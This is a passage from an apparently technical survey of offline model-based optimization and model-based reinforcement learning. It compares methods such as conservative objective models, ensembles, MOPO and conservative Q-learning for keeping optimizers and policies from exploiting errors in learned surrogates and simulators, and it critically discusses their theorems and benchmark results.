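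This correction can give nearly all the weight to a few training designs. If 10 designs out of 1,000 have most of the weight, the surrogate effectively learns from 10 measurements. Trabucco and colleagues warn that very large or very small weights can make the refitting diverge. In their comparison, CbAS did better without autofocusing on six of the eight tasks.

Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks (MINs), from 2019, learn to map scores to designs, the reverse of predicting a design's score. A generative network takes a desired score y and outputs a design, and training makes its designs for each y resemble the designs in the dataset that earned that score. The search then has to choose only the number y, however many numbers a design contains. The network tends to produce designs like those it trained on, which keeps them plausible. But a user who wants an improvement has to ask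 for a higher y than any in the dataset, which requires the network to extrapolate.

All three methods need a generative model that captures what a valid design looks like, and researchers often have to tune that model for each new domain. The generative model failed on Hopper, as the best CbAS controller scored 0.141 and the best one with autofocusing scored 0.137, on a scale where the best controller in the dataset scores 1. The 3,200 example controllers were apparently too few for a generative model to learn what a working set of 5,126 weights looks like.

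An ensemble needs no generative model. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues trained five surrogates and ran gradient ascent on either their average prediction or the lowest of the five. The surrogates tend to agree near the data and differ elsewhere. The lowest prediction is high only if all five rate a design highly, so using it helps avoid designs that only some of them overrate, but not designs that all five overrate.

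### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues' conservative objective models (COMs) use a single surrogate and no generative model. During training, they run the search and lower the surrogate's predictions for the designs where it ends. They took the loss from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning policies from logged data, and the technique for finding overrated designs from work on adversarial examples.

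At each training step, the method draws designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from each of them on the current surrogate. Let μ be the distribution of the designs where these searches end. The surrogate then takes one step towards minimizing

½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + γ · (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)])

The first term is the squared error on the dataset D. The second, with weight γ, lowers the predictions at the endpoints and raises them on the data. Without the increase on the data, the surrogate could reduce its loss by underestimating every design, including those in D. With it, adding a constant to every prediction leaves the second term unchanged, so the term depends only on the difference between predictions at the endpoints and on the data. Because the surrogate changes at every step, the search for overrated designs restarts each time.

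After training, the method runs gradient ascent once more from the best designs in the dataset and returns the result. This search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

A simplified version of the problem shows what the loss does. Suppose the surrogate could set its prediction for every design independently, and let μ(x) and D(x) be the share of endpoints and the share of data at x. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

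f̂(x) = y − γ · (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

With γ = 0.1, the prediction falls by 0.2 for a design three times as common among the search endpoints as in the data, and rises by 0.1 for a design where no search ends. The average change over the endpoints is never positive, because designs that are more common there than in the data get the reductions and also count more in the average. Where searches end but there are no data, the formula would lower the prediction without limit. In a real network, predictions for similar designs change together, which limits the fall.

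Trabucco and colleagues prove a version of this result for neural networks. If γ is large enough, the surrogate's average prediction over the endpoints is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score and the surrogate both have bounded slopes, and that the surrogate's bound is sufficiently larger. It also assumes that random noise spreads the endpoints over every possible design, and that the network behaves like an infinitely wide one, whose output changes linearly with its weights during training. The surrogates in their experiments had two hidden layers of 2,048 units, and the procedure for choosing γ does not ensure that it is large enough for the theorem to apply.

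The COMs paper claims in its introduction that COMs never overestimate designs close to the data, but its theorem concerns only an average. Some individual designs can remain overrated even when the average is low, as the rise of 0.1 in the simplified version illustrates. A lower bound also does not ensure that the surrogate ranks designs correctly. Subtracting 100 from every prediction would produce a lower bound on almost any objective without changing the search.

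Choosing γ is awkward without access to the true score. If it is too small, the surrogate still overrates the endpoints, and if it is too large, the search hardly leaves the data. Trabucco and colleagues replace the choice with a constraint:

E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ

Training increases γ while the gap is larger than τ and reduces it while the gap is smaller. The method rescales the measured scores to a standard deviation of 1 so that one value of τ can be used for many tasks. It uses τ = 0.5 for designs made of continuous numbers and τ = 2 for sequences. With τ = 0.5, the surrogate is allowed to predict that 50 steps of ascent improve an average design by at most half a standard deviation.

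They report that these two values worked on all their tasks, but they could confirm this only with the true scores. A user with a new problem has to trust that the values carry over. They also found that, within the range they tried, larger values of τ made the search more stable. This is odd, because a larger τ permits more optimism, and they do not explain it.

### How well it worked

Trabucco and colleagues compared COMs with earlier methods on seven tasks, five of them from the list above. The other two tasks were designing a fluorescent protein (GFP) and a genetic sequence that raises a gene's output (UTR). Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that the worst design in the full dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. On most tasks, the methods were given only part of that dataset. The COMs scores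 for the last four tasks in the table come from *Design-Bench*, and they reproduce the published average of 0.985.

| Task | Best training design | CbAS | Plain ascent | Ensemble minimum | Ensemble mean | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP (protein) | 0.789 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Eight DNA letters | 0.439 | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| UTR (gene output) | 0.593 | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.699 |
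| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.503 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.439 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.876 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.445 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.141 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 1.586 | 2.056 |
| Average of all seven | 0.667 | 0.699 | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.852 | 0.985 |
| Average without Hopper | 0.612 | 0.793 | 0.704 | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.807 |

COMs had the highest average and were the only method to beat the best training design on every task. The benefit was clearest on Ant, where COMs scored 0.944 and plain ascent scored 0.293. Even the best of plain ascent's 128 designs was much worse than a robot already in the dataset. On the superconductor task, however, plain ascent worked well and COMs scored lower, at 0.439 against 0.518, which suggests that the penalty restricted the search unnecessarily.

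The ensembles also beat plain ascent on average. Taking the mean of the five predictions worked about as well as taking the minimum, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging out the networks' individual errors, and little from being more cautious where they disagree. On Ant, both ensembles fell short of the best training design, as one would expect if the five networks made similar mistakes.

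Much of COMs' lead comes from the Hopper task. Without it, COMs average 0.807 and CbAS averages 0.793, a small difference for averages over eight runs. The comparison with plain ascent is also complicated because plain ascent took 200 steps and COMs took 50, and a shorter search might have helped plain ascent too. The plots of true score at each step partly ease this concern, because plain ascent did well only within a narrow range of steps, while COMs held their score as the search continued.

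Scoring a method by the best of its 128 designs is also generous. Trabucco and colleagues reported median scores as well, which averaged 0.590 for COMs, 0.574 for MINs and 0.464 for plain ascent. The median COMs design scored slightly below the best training design on Ant (0.519) and well below it on Hopper (0.375). On these tasks, a laboratory that can test 128 candidates would gain from COMs, but one that tested a single COMs candidate chosen at random would often do better with the best design it already had.

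### How far to trust the benchmark

A benchmark needs the true scores of new designs. For the short DNA sequences, earlier researchers had measured every possible sequence, and the robot tasks use a simulator. For the superconductors and a drug-design task called ChEMBL, the test oracle that supplies the "true" score is itself a learned model. *Design-Bench* uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

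A search can reach designs that the oracle also overrates, as with the gold model in the language-model experiments, and the benchmark then counts an exploit as a success. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues accept that this makes the benchmark less realistic. They argue that the oracles should be more accurate than the surrogates because the oracles' training data is larger and includes better designs than the methods see. On held-out data, the rank correlation between the oracle's predictions and the measurements, which is 1 when both give the same order, was about 0.92 for superconductors and 0.71 for ChEMBL. Both figures describe designs like those in the dataset, but the search tends to leave the dataset. A random forest also predicts averages of measured values, so it can never score a design above the best result in its own data.

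Kim and colleagues consider inaccurate oracles a main limitation of scientific design tasks in general because they make evaluations less convincing. Of the 20 such tasks in their review, 12 use a learned model as the oracle. Kim and colleagues see promise in Ehrlich functions, formulas that imitate features of real biological sequences, such as interactions between distant positions. The true score of a design under these formulas can be calculated exactly with little compute.

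The methods scored nearly the same on some tasks. On GFP, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, and the UTR scores all lay between 0.684 and 0.707. *Design-Bench* later dropped both tasks for this reason, though they were two of the seven in the original COMs comparison. Hopper has a different flaw, because each controller's score comes from a single simulated run. If runs of the same controller vary, picking the best of 128 partly selects lucky runs, which is the optimizer's curse in the evaluation itself.

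The 2022 version of *Design-Bench* partially tests whether the early ranking holds, though two *Design-Bench* authors are also the first authors of the COMs paper. It adds ChEMBL, a longer DNA task and a search for neural network architectures. Its published scores, averaged over all eight tasks, are 0.90 for COMs, 0.77 for the ensemble mean, and 0.72 for Bayesian optimization, which looks for the largest expected improvement under a probabilistic model. Without the Hopper task, COMs average 0.73, slightly behind Bayesian optimization at 0.75 and level with CMA-ES, an older evolutionary method that samples designs around its current guess and moves towards the highest-scoring ones.

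COMs still beat the best training design on all eight tasks, and no other method did. The evidence that they are reliable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rank first. Even their reliability is somewhat uncertain, because their margin on the architecture task is small compared with the variation between runs. The ChEMBL results are also suspect, since COMs have a raw score more than eight times that of any other method in one table but rank third in another.

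Trabucco and colleagues found that two simple methods, CMA-ES and plain gradient ascent, were each competitive with much more complicated methods on four of the eight tasks. Earlier papers had reported poor results for plain gradient ascent, and part of the difference came from how the data was prepared. On Hopper, gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse when Trabucco's team did not first rescale the designs and scores to a common range.

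### Later methods

Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, try to make the surrogate smoother, whereas COMs lower its predictions. They argue that designs get overrated because a neural network's output can jump after a tiny change in its input. Their method adds random noise to the training designs and fits the surrogate to stay accurate even under the worst small change to its weights. At every step of the search, it looks for weights close to the trained ones that make the prediction flat around the current design while barely changing the predicted value. It then uses the adjusted surrogate to compute the next step.

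Yu and colleagues report the best result on four of six *Design-Bench* tasks and the second best on the other two. Their method averaged 1.705, and the next best averaged 1.687, about 1% less. These averages are not comparable with 0.985 because they cover a different set of tasks from the seven in the table. Yu and colleagues took most of the rival methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods.

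Trabucco and colleagues object in the COMs paper that smoothing may not help when the true score is itself jagged. D'Kitty's front leg is an example of how sharply the score can change. A smooth surrogate will then be wrong about some small changes that matter. Which approach is better should therefore depend on how smooth the objective is, which the user usually does not know in advance.

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, also keep the search near the data, but without estimating how probable each design is. They train a second network, the source critic, to output high values for designs from the dataset and low values for designs from the search. The search then maximizes the surrogate's prediction under the constraint that the critic's value for a candidate is at least its average value for designs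 in the dataset.

A weight λ turns the constraint into a penalty, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. COMs also adjust their penalty's weight, but only during training. Yao and colleagues recalculate λ during the search by trying 200 settings, from no penalty to one that outweighs the surrogate entirely. Their method does not change the surrogate, so it also works with surrogates that the user cannot retrain.

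They criticize earlier evaluations for assuming more true measurements than most users can make, especially in medicine, so they also score each method on a single proposed design. With Bayesian optimization as the search method, their approach had an average rank of 3.8 across tasks, against 5.5 for the runner-up. When they allowed 128 designs, the ranks were 3.0 and 4.6. These average ranks don't show how large the differences in performance were. The constraint may also be too strict for some problems, since *Design-Bench* argues that the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data, and designs there may look less typical than the average one.

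### Testing the designs that the search picks

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, examine how a user could find out whether to trust a surrogate. They begin with a case from materials science in which researchers used a model to screen millions of candidate crystals for stability, and an automated laboratory working from its rankings reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known. Some of these errors were in identifying what the laboratory had made, so they can't all be attributed to the surrogate.

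Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can explain nearly all the variance in the true scores and still rank the worst candidate first, and that a very inaccurate surrogate can rank the best one first. A surrogate's top-ranked candidate is always within ε of the best available exactly when the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true scores differ by more than ε. By this standard, lowering the predictions for overrated designs helps only if it corrects their place in the ranking.

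The usual way to check for overrated designs is to measure randomly chosen candidates. If a surrogate badly overrates a fraction p of all candidates, the probability that its top choice from N candidates is one of them can be roughly Np. This is how a rare flaw determined the top choice in the first section's worked example. To guarantee that top choices fail at most 5% of the time when N = 1,000, a user would need on the order of 20,000 random measurements.

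The better check imitates how the surrogate will be used. The user repeatedly draws a pool of candidates and measures only the one the surrogate selects. If 59 selected candidates in a row are not overrated, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, whatever the size of the pool. This shows only that the selected candidates are as good as predicted. Checking that the surrogate hasn't missed a much better candidate takes far more measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that any such test needs, in the worst case, a number of measurements on the order of N divided by the permitted failure rate.

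This scheme can also use conservative surrogates. If a check shows that a surrogate overrates at most a fraction p of candidates by more than some margin, then a design chosen from N sampled candidates has a true value no lower than its predicted value minus that margin, with probability at least 1 − Np. For p = 1 in 10,000 and N = 1,000, that is at least 90%. A user can check this property for a particular surrogate, whereas the COMs theorem relies on assumptions about how the surrogate was trained.

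Ma and Zhao tested their approach on tasks where they knew the true score of every candidate, including 1,728 training configurations and 15,625 neural network architectures. They fitted 432 surrogates and compared each one's audit result with how well its choices performed. With 120 rounds of auditing, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.94. The correlation between R², the share of variance that a surrogate explains, and the loss from trusting its choices was as low as 0.33. Using surrogates that passed the audit cut the number of true measurements per verified design by a factor of 25, or 14 when the count included the measurements used for auditing and training over a campaign of 100 designs.

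These tasks have a fixed set of candidates, which is an easier setting than a gradient search that can leave the data altogether. The audit's result also applies only to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, so a user has to repeat the audit after retraining the surrogate or changing the search. Each audit requires new measurements, which strict offline MBO does not allow.

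## How does reinforcement learning cope with policies that exploit a learned model?

Unlike an offline optimizer, an agent that learns by acting can often try its choices in the real environment and record what happens. Model-based reinforcement learning therefore has some remedies for agents that can return to the environment and others for agents that have only a log of past behaviour.

A dynamics model, or world model, is a simulator that the agent learns. It predicts the next state, and often the reward, from an action and the current state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. Feeding each predicted state back into the model produces a simulated run, called a rollout. A policy can train on millions of rollouts because they require only computation.

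### The monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent on a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random, fitted a simulator to the recordings, and trained the policy entirely inside it. In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way.

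In Ha and Schmidhuber's work, the policy's input included the learned simulator's internal state, which helped it find ways to exploit the simulator. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To remedy this, they made the simulator more random. The simulator predicts a distribution over what happens next, and a temperature setting controls how widely it samples from that distribution. The table shows average scores in the simulator and in the real game. In the real game, a random policy scores 210, and a score of 750 counts as solving the task.

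| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The policy got a nearly perfect score in simulation without learning to dodge, then did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Higher temperatures made loopholes harder to find, but too much randomness left the policy little to learn from. Choosing the temperature by simulated score would have selected the policy that did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing policies in the real game.

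### Model bias

The problem is older than this example. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) called it model bias, meaning that model-based methods assume the learned simulator resembles the real environment closely enough, and cited papers from 1997 that had already discussed it. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase "model exploitation" became established only after *World Models* and a 2019 paper on short rollouts.

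Deisenroth and Rasmussen attribute the problem to choosing a single function from the many that fit the data, because its predictions away from the data are arbitrary and come with no measure of uncertainty. They instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which grows away from the data. Their method, PILCO, carries this uncertainty through the rollout and chooses the policy with the best expected result. Succeeding under only one of the plausible functions does little to improve a policy's expected result, because the expectation covers the others too.

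After each search, PILCO runs the new policy once on the real system, adds the recording to its data and refits the model. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real moving cart from 17.5 seconds of experience, and to control a simulated unicycle from about 30 seconds. However, Gaussian processes need a lot of computation for large datasets, and the usual kind assumes smooth motion, which does not suit a robot whose feet hit the ground.

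### How small errors add up

Suppose that at each step the simulator agrees with reality with probability 1 − δ. By step t, the simulated run has parted from the real one with a probability of at most tδ. For δ = 1%, the chance of a departure within 100 steps is 63%. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and r_max, and the agent discounts a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, the simulated return can exceed the real one by at most

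Σ γᵗ · tδ · r_max = δ · r_max · γ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. For γ = 0.99 it is 100, so an error of 1% per step allows a gap of 99 r_max out of a largest possible return of 100 r_max. The gap grows with the square of the horizon, as the number of mistakes did in Levine and colleagues' imitation example.

Such a gap does no harm if the simulator still ranks policies correctly, but in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that it almost never ranks all of them correctly. Apart from degenerate cases, a simulator either orders all policies exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair, and this remains true among policies that are close to optimal. Small reversals may not matter, so they also derive the longest effective horizon at which no reversal can exceed ε in both the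 simulator and reality. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, and δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends it only to 101 steps, so the horizon grows much more slowly than the error shrinks. The theorem also defines δ as the simulator's worst error over all states and actions, which a developer cannot determine from the average error on test data.

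### Ensembles and short rollouts

Neural networks handle large datasets and abrupt changes better than Gaussian processes, but they overfit small datasets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Each network predicts a distribution over next states. The spread of that distribution represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data.

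PETS plans with an ensemble of learned networks. At each step, the planner proposes many sequences of actions and simulates each one several times, using different networks. It scores each sequence by its average reward and carries out the first action of the best one. It then plans again from the real state that follows, which stops errors from building up over a whole run.

Averaging the five networks' predictions limits the effect of one network's mistake. Suppose one network wrongly predicts a reward of 100 for a strange manoeuvre, the other four predict 0, and all five predict 30 for an ordinary one. The averages are 20 and 30, so the planner chooses the ordinary manoeuvre. But PETS does not penalize disagreement between the networks, so if the mistaken network predicted 200, the average would be 40 and the planner would choose the strange manoeuvre.

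PETS matched the final performance of leading model-free methods, which learn from real experience without a simulator, on several simulated control tasks. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic (SAC) and 125 times fewer than PPO. Planning with learned models has been less consistent on physical robots. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that plan with a video-prediction model for tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. It reports that their performance is inconsistent because the planner can exploit errors in both the model and the reward function.

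Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble with much shorter rollouts. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts each rollout from a state that the agent has really visited, runs the current policy for k simulated steps, and trains the policy on many such runs. Let ε_π measure how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the simulator's error under the current policy. Once its terms are collected, their bound says that the real return is at least the return of these branched runs minus

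2 r_max · [γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k ε_m/(1 − γ)]

The first term is the penalty for relying on old data, and it shrinks as k grows. The second is the penalty for relying on the simulator, and it grows with k. Going from k to k + 1 steps improves the guarantee exactly when γᵏ ε_π > ε_m. For γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m is higher than ε_π, the best length is zero, which means not using the simulator.

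Janner and colleagues first assumed that the simulator's error grows by 2ε_π as the policy moves away from the data. The condition then becomes γᵏ ε_π > ε_m + 2ε_π, which never holds, so under this assumption it is best never to use the simulator. They therefore measured the error and found that it grew as the policy moved away, but more slowly when the simulator had more training data. This measurement justifies short rollouts, but it also makes the guarantee depend on an estimate of how well a network generalizes.

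On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance SAC reached after 3 million. Janner and colleagues conclude that ensembles and short rollouts together are enough to prevent model exploitation. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) disputes this, arguing that limiting the damage does not eliminate the exploitation, and uses single-step rollouts. It also reports that MBPO takes more computation, with 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the learned model is reliable and adapts its rollouts accordingly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents short rollouts as a standard technique. It notes that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many simulated transitions as real ones, but that the real ones remain essential as a check on model bias.

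### Going back to the environment

PILCO, PETS and MBPO all keep collecting real data as the policy improves. If the policy exploits an error in the simulator, the data from its next real run show what actually happens, and refitting to them corrects the simulator at that point. Fresh comparisons protected the Atari agents in the same way.

Ha and Schmidhuber propose a similar loop for tasks in which random play reaches only a small part of the environment. They also suggest rewarding the agent for visiting states that the simulator predicts badly, because data from those states would improve the simulator most. Collecting data this way only makes sense if failed attempts do little harm. A hospital cannot try out a treatment policy on patients to find errors in its model, and a damaged robot may cost more than the data are worth.

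### Paying the policy less where the simulator is unsure

Offline reinforcement learning has only the log. Model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO), which Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a policy in the simulator with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error when the agent takes action a in state s, and λ is the price of that error. The formula comes from a bound on how much a policy can gain from the simulator's mistakes. Let J(π) be the real return of policy π, Ĵ(π) its simulated return, and U(π) the expected discounted sum of u along its simulated runs. At each step, the simulator may send the policy to a better state than reality would. Suppose u is at least as large as the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the largest difference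 in the probability they give to any event. The step is then worth at most u times the largest possible future return, r_max/(1 − γ). Adding up the steps gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ λ · U(π), where λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ)

The return under the reduced reward is Ĵ(π) − λU(π), so it never exceeds the real return. If π̂ is the policy that maximizes it, then for every other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · U(π)

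The simulator can underestimate a good policy's return by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). The resulting policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the simulator is accurate, including policies better than the one that produced the log.

The guarantee holds only if u is never smaller than the error, and nobody knows how to ensure this for a neural network. In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, and its developers chose λ separately for each dataset. A user without access to the real environment has no direct way to choose λ.

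The usual benchmark was D4RL, a collection of logs mostly from simulated robots. Its scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Averaged over twelve logs from three robots, MOPO scored about 37 and MBPO, which has no penalty, about 24. The penalty helped most on a half-cheetah log that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 63 and MBPO 10. It hurt performance on the corresponding log for a one-legged hopper, where MOPO scored 24 and MBPO 56.

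Two further tests required the policy to behave in ways the data did not show. In one, the data came from a half-cheetah running, and the new reward function also rewarded jumping. MOPO scored about 4,000, compared with about 1,800 for the best run in the data. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk at an angle it had not practised, and MOPO scored about 2,500, compared with 2,300 for the best run. A policy trained with a penalty for uncertainty can therefore do more than imitate the data, although the second gain was small.

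MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues also published in 2020, replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. If the networks in an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold about what an action will do, the simulated run moves to a halt state, where it stays and receives a low reward. Otherwise the reward does not change. The loss guarantee has a similar form, with one part for the simulator's error in the well-known region and another for the discounted chance that the best policy leaves that region. MOReL averaged a score of about 64 on twelve D4RL logs of the same kind. A cut-off is easier to reason about than a gradual penalty, but the choice of threshold matters a great deal because an action just past it receives the full penalty.

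### Conservative Q-learning

Model-free offline methods have no simulator, but the policy can still exploit a learned model, the Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state in the log and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. If the log has no example of a′ in s′, the target depends on a guess. Because the policy prefers actions with high Q-values, it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated, and training then passes these errors back to earlier states.

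Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

½ E_D[(Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, a′))²] + α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)])

Conservative objective models later borrowed this penalty and applied it to designs. Here μ is a distribution that favours actions with high Q-values. By the same reasoning as for designs, the penalty shifts the target for action a in state s by

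−α · (μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

where β(a|s) is the share of action a in the log at state s. Suppose the log contains action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and both μ and the policy choose each half the time. The value of A then rises by 0.44α and the value of B falls by 4α. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the change is −1.78α.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the estimated value of the policy at each state in the log is no higher than its true value. As with designs, the bound applies only to an average, so the Q-function can still overrate an individual action such as A. Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods, especially on logs that mixed several kinds of behaviour. COMBO, a later method, combines the two approaches. It lowers the values of unfamiliar states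 and actions that a simulator generates, so it needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty.

### What pessimism can guarantee

A single choice with no later steps illustrates the principle these methods share. Suppose a log contains 1,001 actions. One has a true average reward of 1 and appears 100 times. The others have a true average of 0 and appear once each, and every recorded reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest recorded reward among the rare actions is about 3.24 on average, so choosing the action with the highest recorded average almost always picks one whose true average is 0.

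A penalty of four standard errors lowers the average by 4 for an action seen once and by 0.4 for the one seen 100 times. The best rare action then scores about −0.76 and the common one about 0.6, so the choice is correct. More generally, if the penalty b(a) is at least as large as the error in the estimate for every action a, the action with the highest penalized estimate is worse than the best action a* by at most 2b(a*). This bound depends on how well the log covers the best action but not on how well it covers the others.

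In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang (2021) extended this result to sequences of decisions. The loss of their pessimistic method is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur in the real environment. They also proved that, for a class of environments with linear structure, no method can do much better in the worst case. Earlier guarantees often required logged data that covers everything, but theirs does not.

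Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measured coverage with a number C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the log does. If an expert produced the log, C* is 1. For single decisions in S different situations, with N records, the loss of a pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to

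√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

ignoring logarithms. With S = 100 and N = 10,000, this is 0.01 for an expert's log and 0.11 for a log with C* = 2. The data requirement therefore grows quickly once the log stops being an expert's, but a log with a moderate C* still allows learning. In a real problem, nobody can compute C* without knowing the best policy.

The case for pessimism is weaker than these theorems may suggest. In 2021, Chenjun Xiao and colleagues studied how to choose among a finite set of actions using logged data, and proved that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all optimal by the usual worst-case standard. A rule that does very well on one problem must do much worse than another rule on some other problem. Pessimism does better under a standard that allows larger losses on problems where the best value is hard to estimate from the log. That standard is reasonable for someone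 who wants to do well when the data are informative, but the mathematics does not require it.

### When the simulator is not at fault

Anya Sims and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that existing offline methods failed completely when they replaced the learned simulators with the true dynamics. Most of these methods assume that model exploitation causes the failures, but if it did, a perfect simulator should have prevented them.

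In offline training, short rollouts lead to overestimated Q-values. Suppose each rollout starts from a logged state and lasts five steps. Some states can be reached only at the fifth step. Training uses their Q-values to compute targets for the step before, but never updates them, because no simulated transition starts from those states. The policy learns to seek out the ones whose Q-values are too high, and the overestimates spread to earlier steps. In online learning, the agent can visit these states in the real environment, and later rollouts can then start from them.

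This also explains why uncertainty penalties seemed to correct for errors in the simulator. Edge states tend to lie far from the data, where the penalty is high, so it keeps the policy away from them. If the simulator becomes perfect, the uncertainty and the penalty both fall to zero, and the policy returns to the edge states. Sims and colleagues instead train several Q-functions, use the disagreement among them to detect edge states, and lower the values of those states. This method keeps working as the simulator improves.

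The result shows that D4RL scores are weak evidence about whether a policy is exploiting the dynamics model or the Q-function, since a penalty aimed at one can suppress errors in the other. Policies can still exploit a dynamics model. The Doom policy trained on complete simulated runs with an evolutionary algorithm that used no Q-function, so its trick with the fireballs did exploit the simulator.

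### Repairing the simulator

Recent planners use both short horizons and penalties. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) improves a few candidate action sequences by gradient ascent on a learned model, looking only three steps ahead and using a Q-function to estimate the value of later steps. Because the method it builds on overestimates values, *Dream-MPC* subtracts 0.01 times an uncertainty estimate, which is the average of several Q-functions multiplied by their standard deviation. This penalty targets errors in the value estimates, which Sims and colleagues also identified as a source of failure. Where the average value is negative, however, the penalty becomes a bonus for disagreement among the Q-functions.

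Conservative methods leave the learned simulator's errors in place and keep the policy away from them. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy try to correct the errors with human judgment, without new data from the environment. People can often spot unrealistic behaviour, such as an object passing through a wall, even in tasks they could not demonstrate. The researchers therefore ask a labeller to pick the more realistic of two simulated transitions. They train the simulator on these choices with the loss used for reward models, replacing the reward with the log-probability that the simulator gives each transition.

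Whether a labeller's feedback discourages or reinforces an exploit can depend on what the labeller is asked to judge. In one example, a simulated agent crosses a maze in three steps by clipping through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridors. A labeller asked to judge success may prefer the shorter route and so reinforce the exploit, whereas one asked to judge realism would reject it.

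Comparisons carry much less information than observed transitions. A simulator learned from scratch needed about a million comparison labels to roughly match the error from 1,000 recorded transitions, though on one puzzle the labels did far better. RENEW therefore collects labels mostly for situations where an ensemble of three networks disagrees. In 10-by-10 mazes, a simulator trained on 500 recorded transitions predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. Adding 1,600 labels raised this to 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random and to 97.2% when they were chosen for uncertainty. In 20-by-20 mazes the advantage was smaller, with 94.9% for uncertain situations and 93.2% for random ones. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, labels on random situations made the simulator worse, while labels on uncertain ones improved it.

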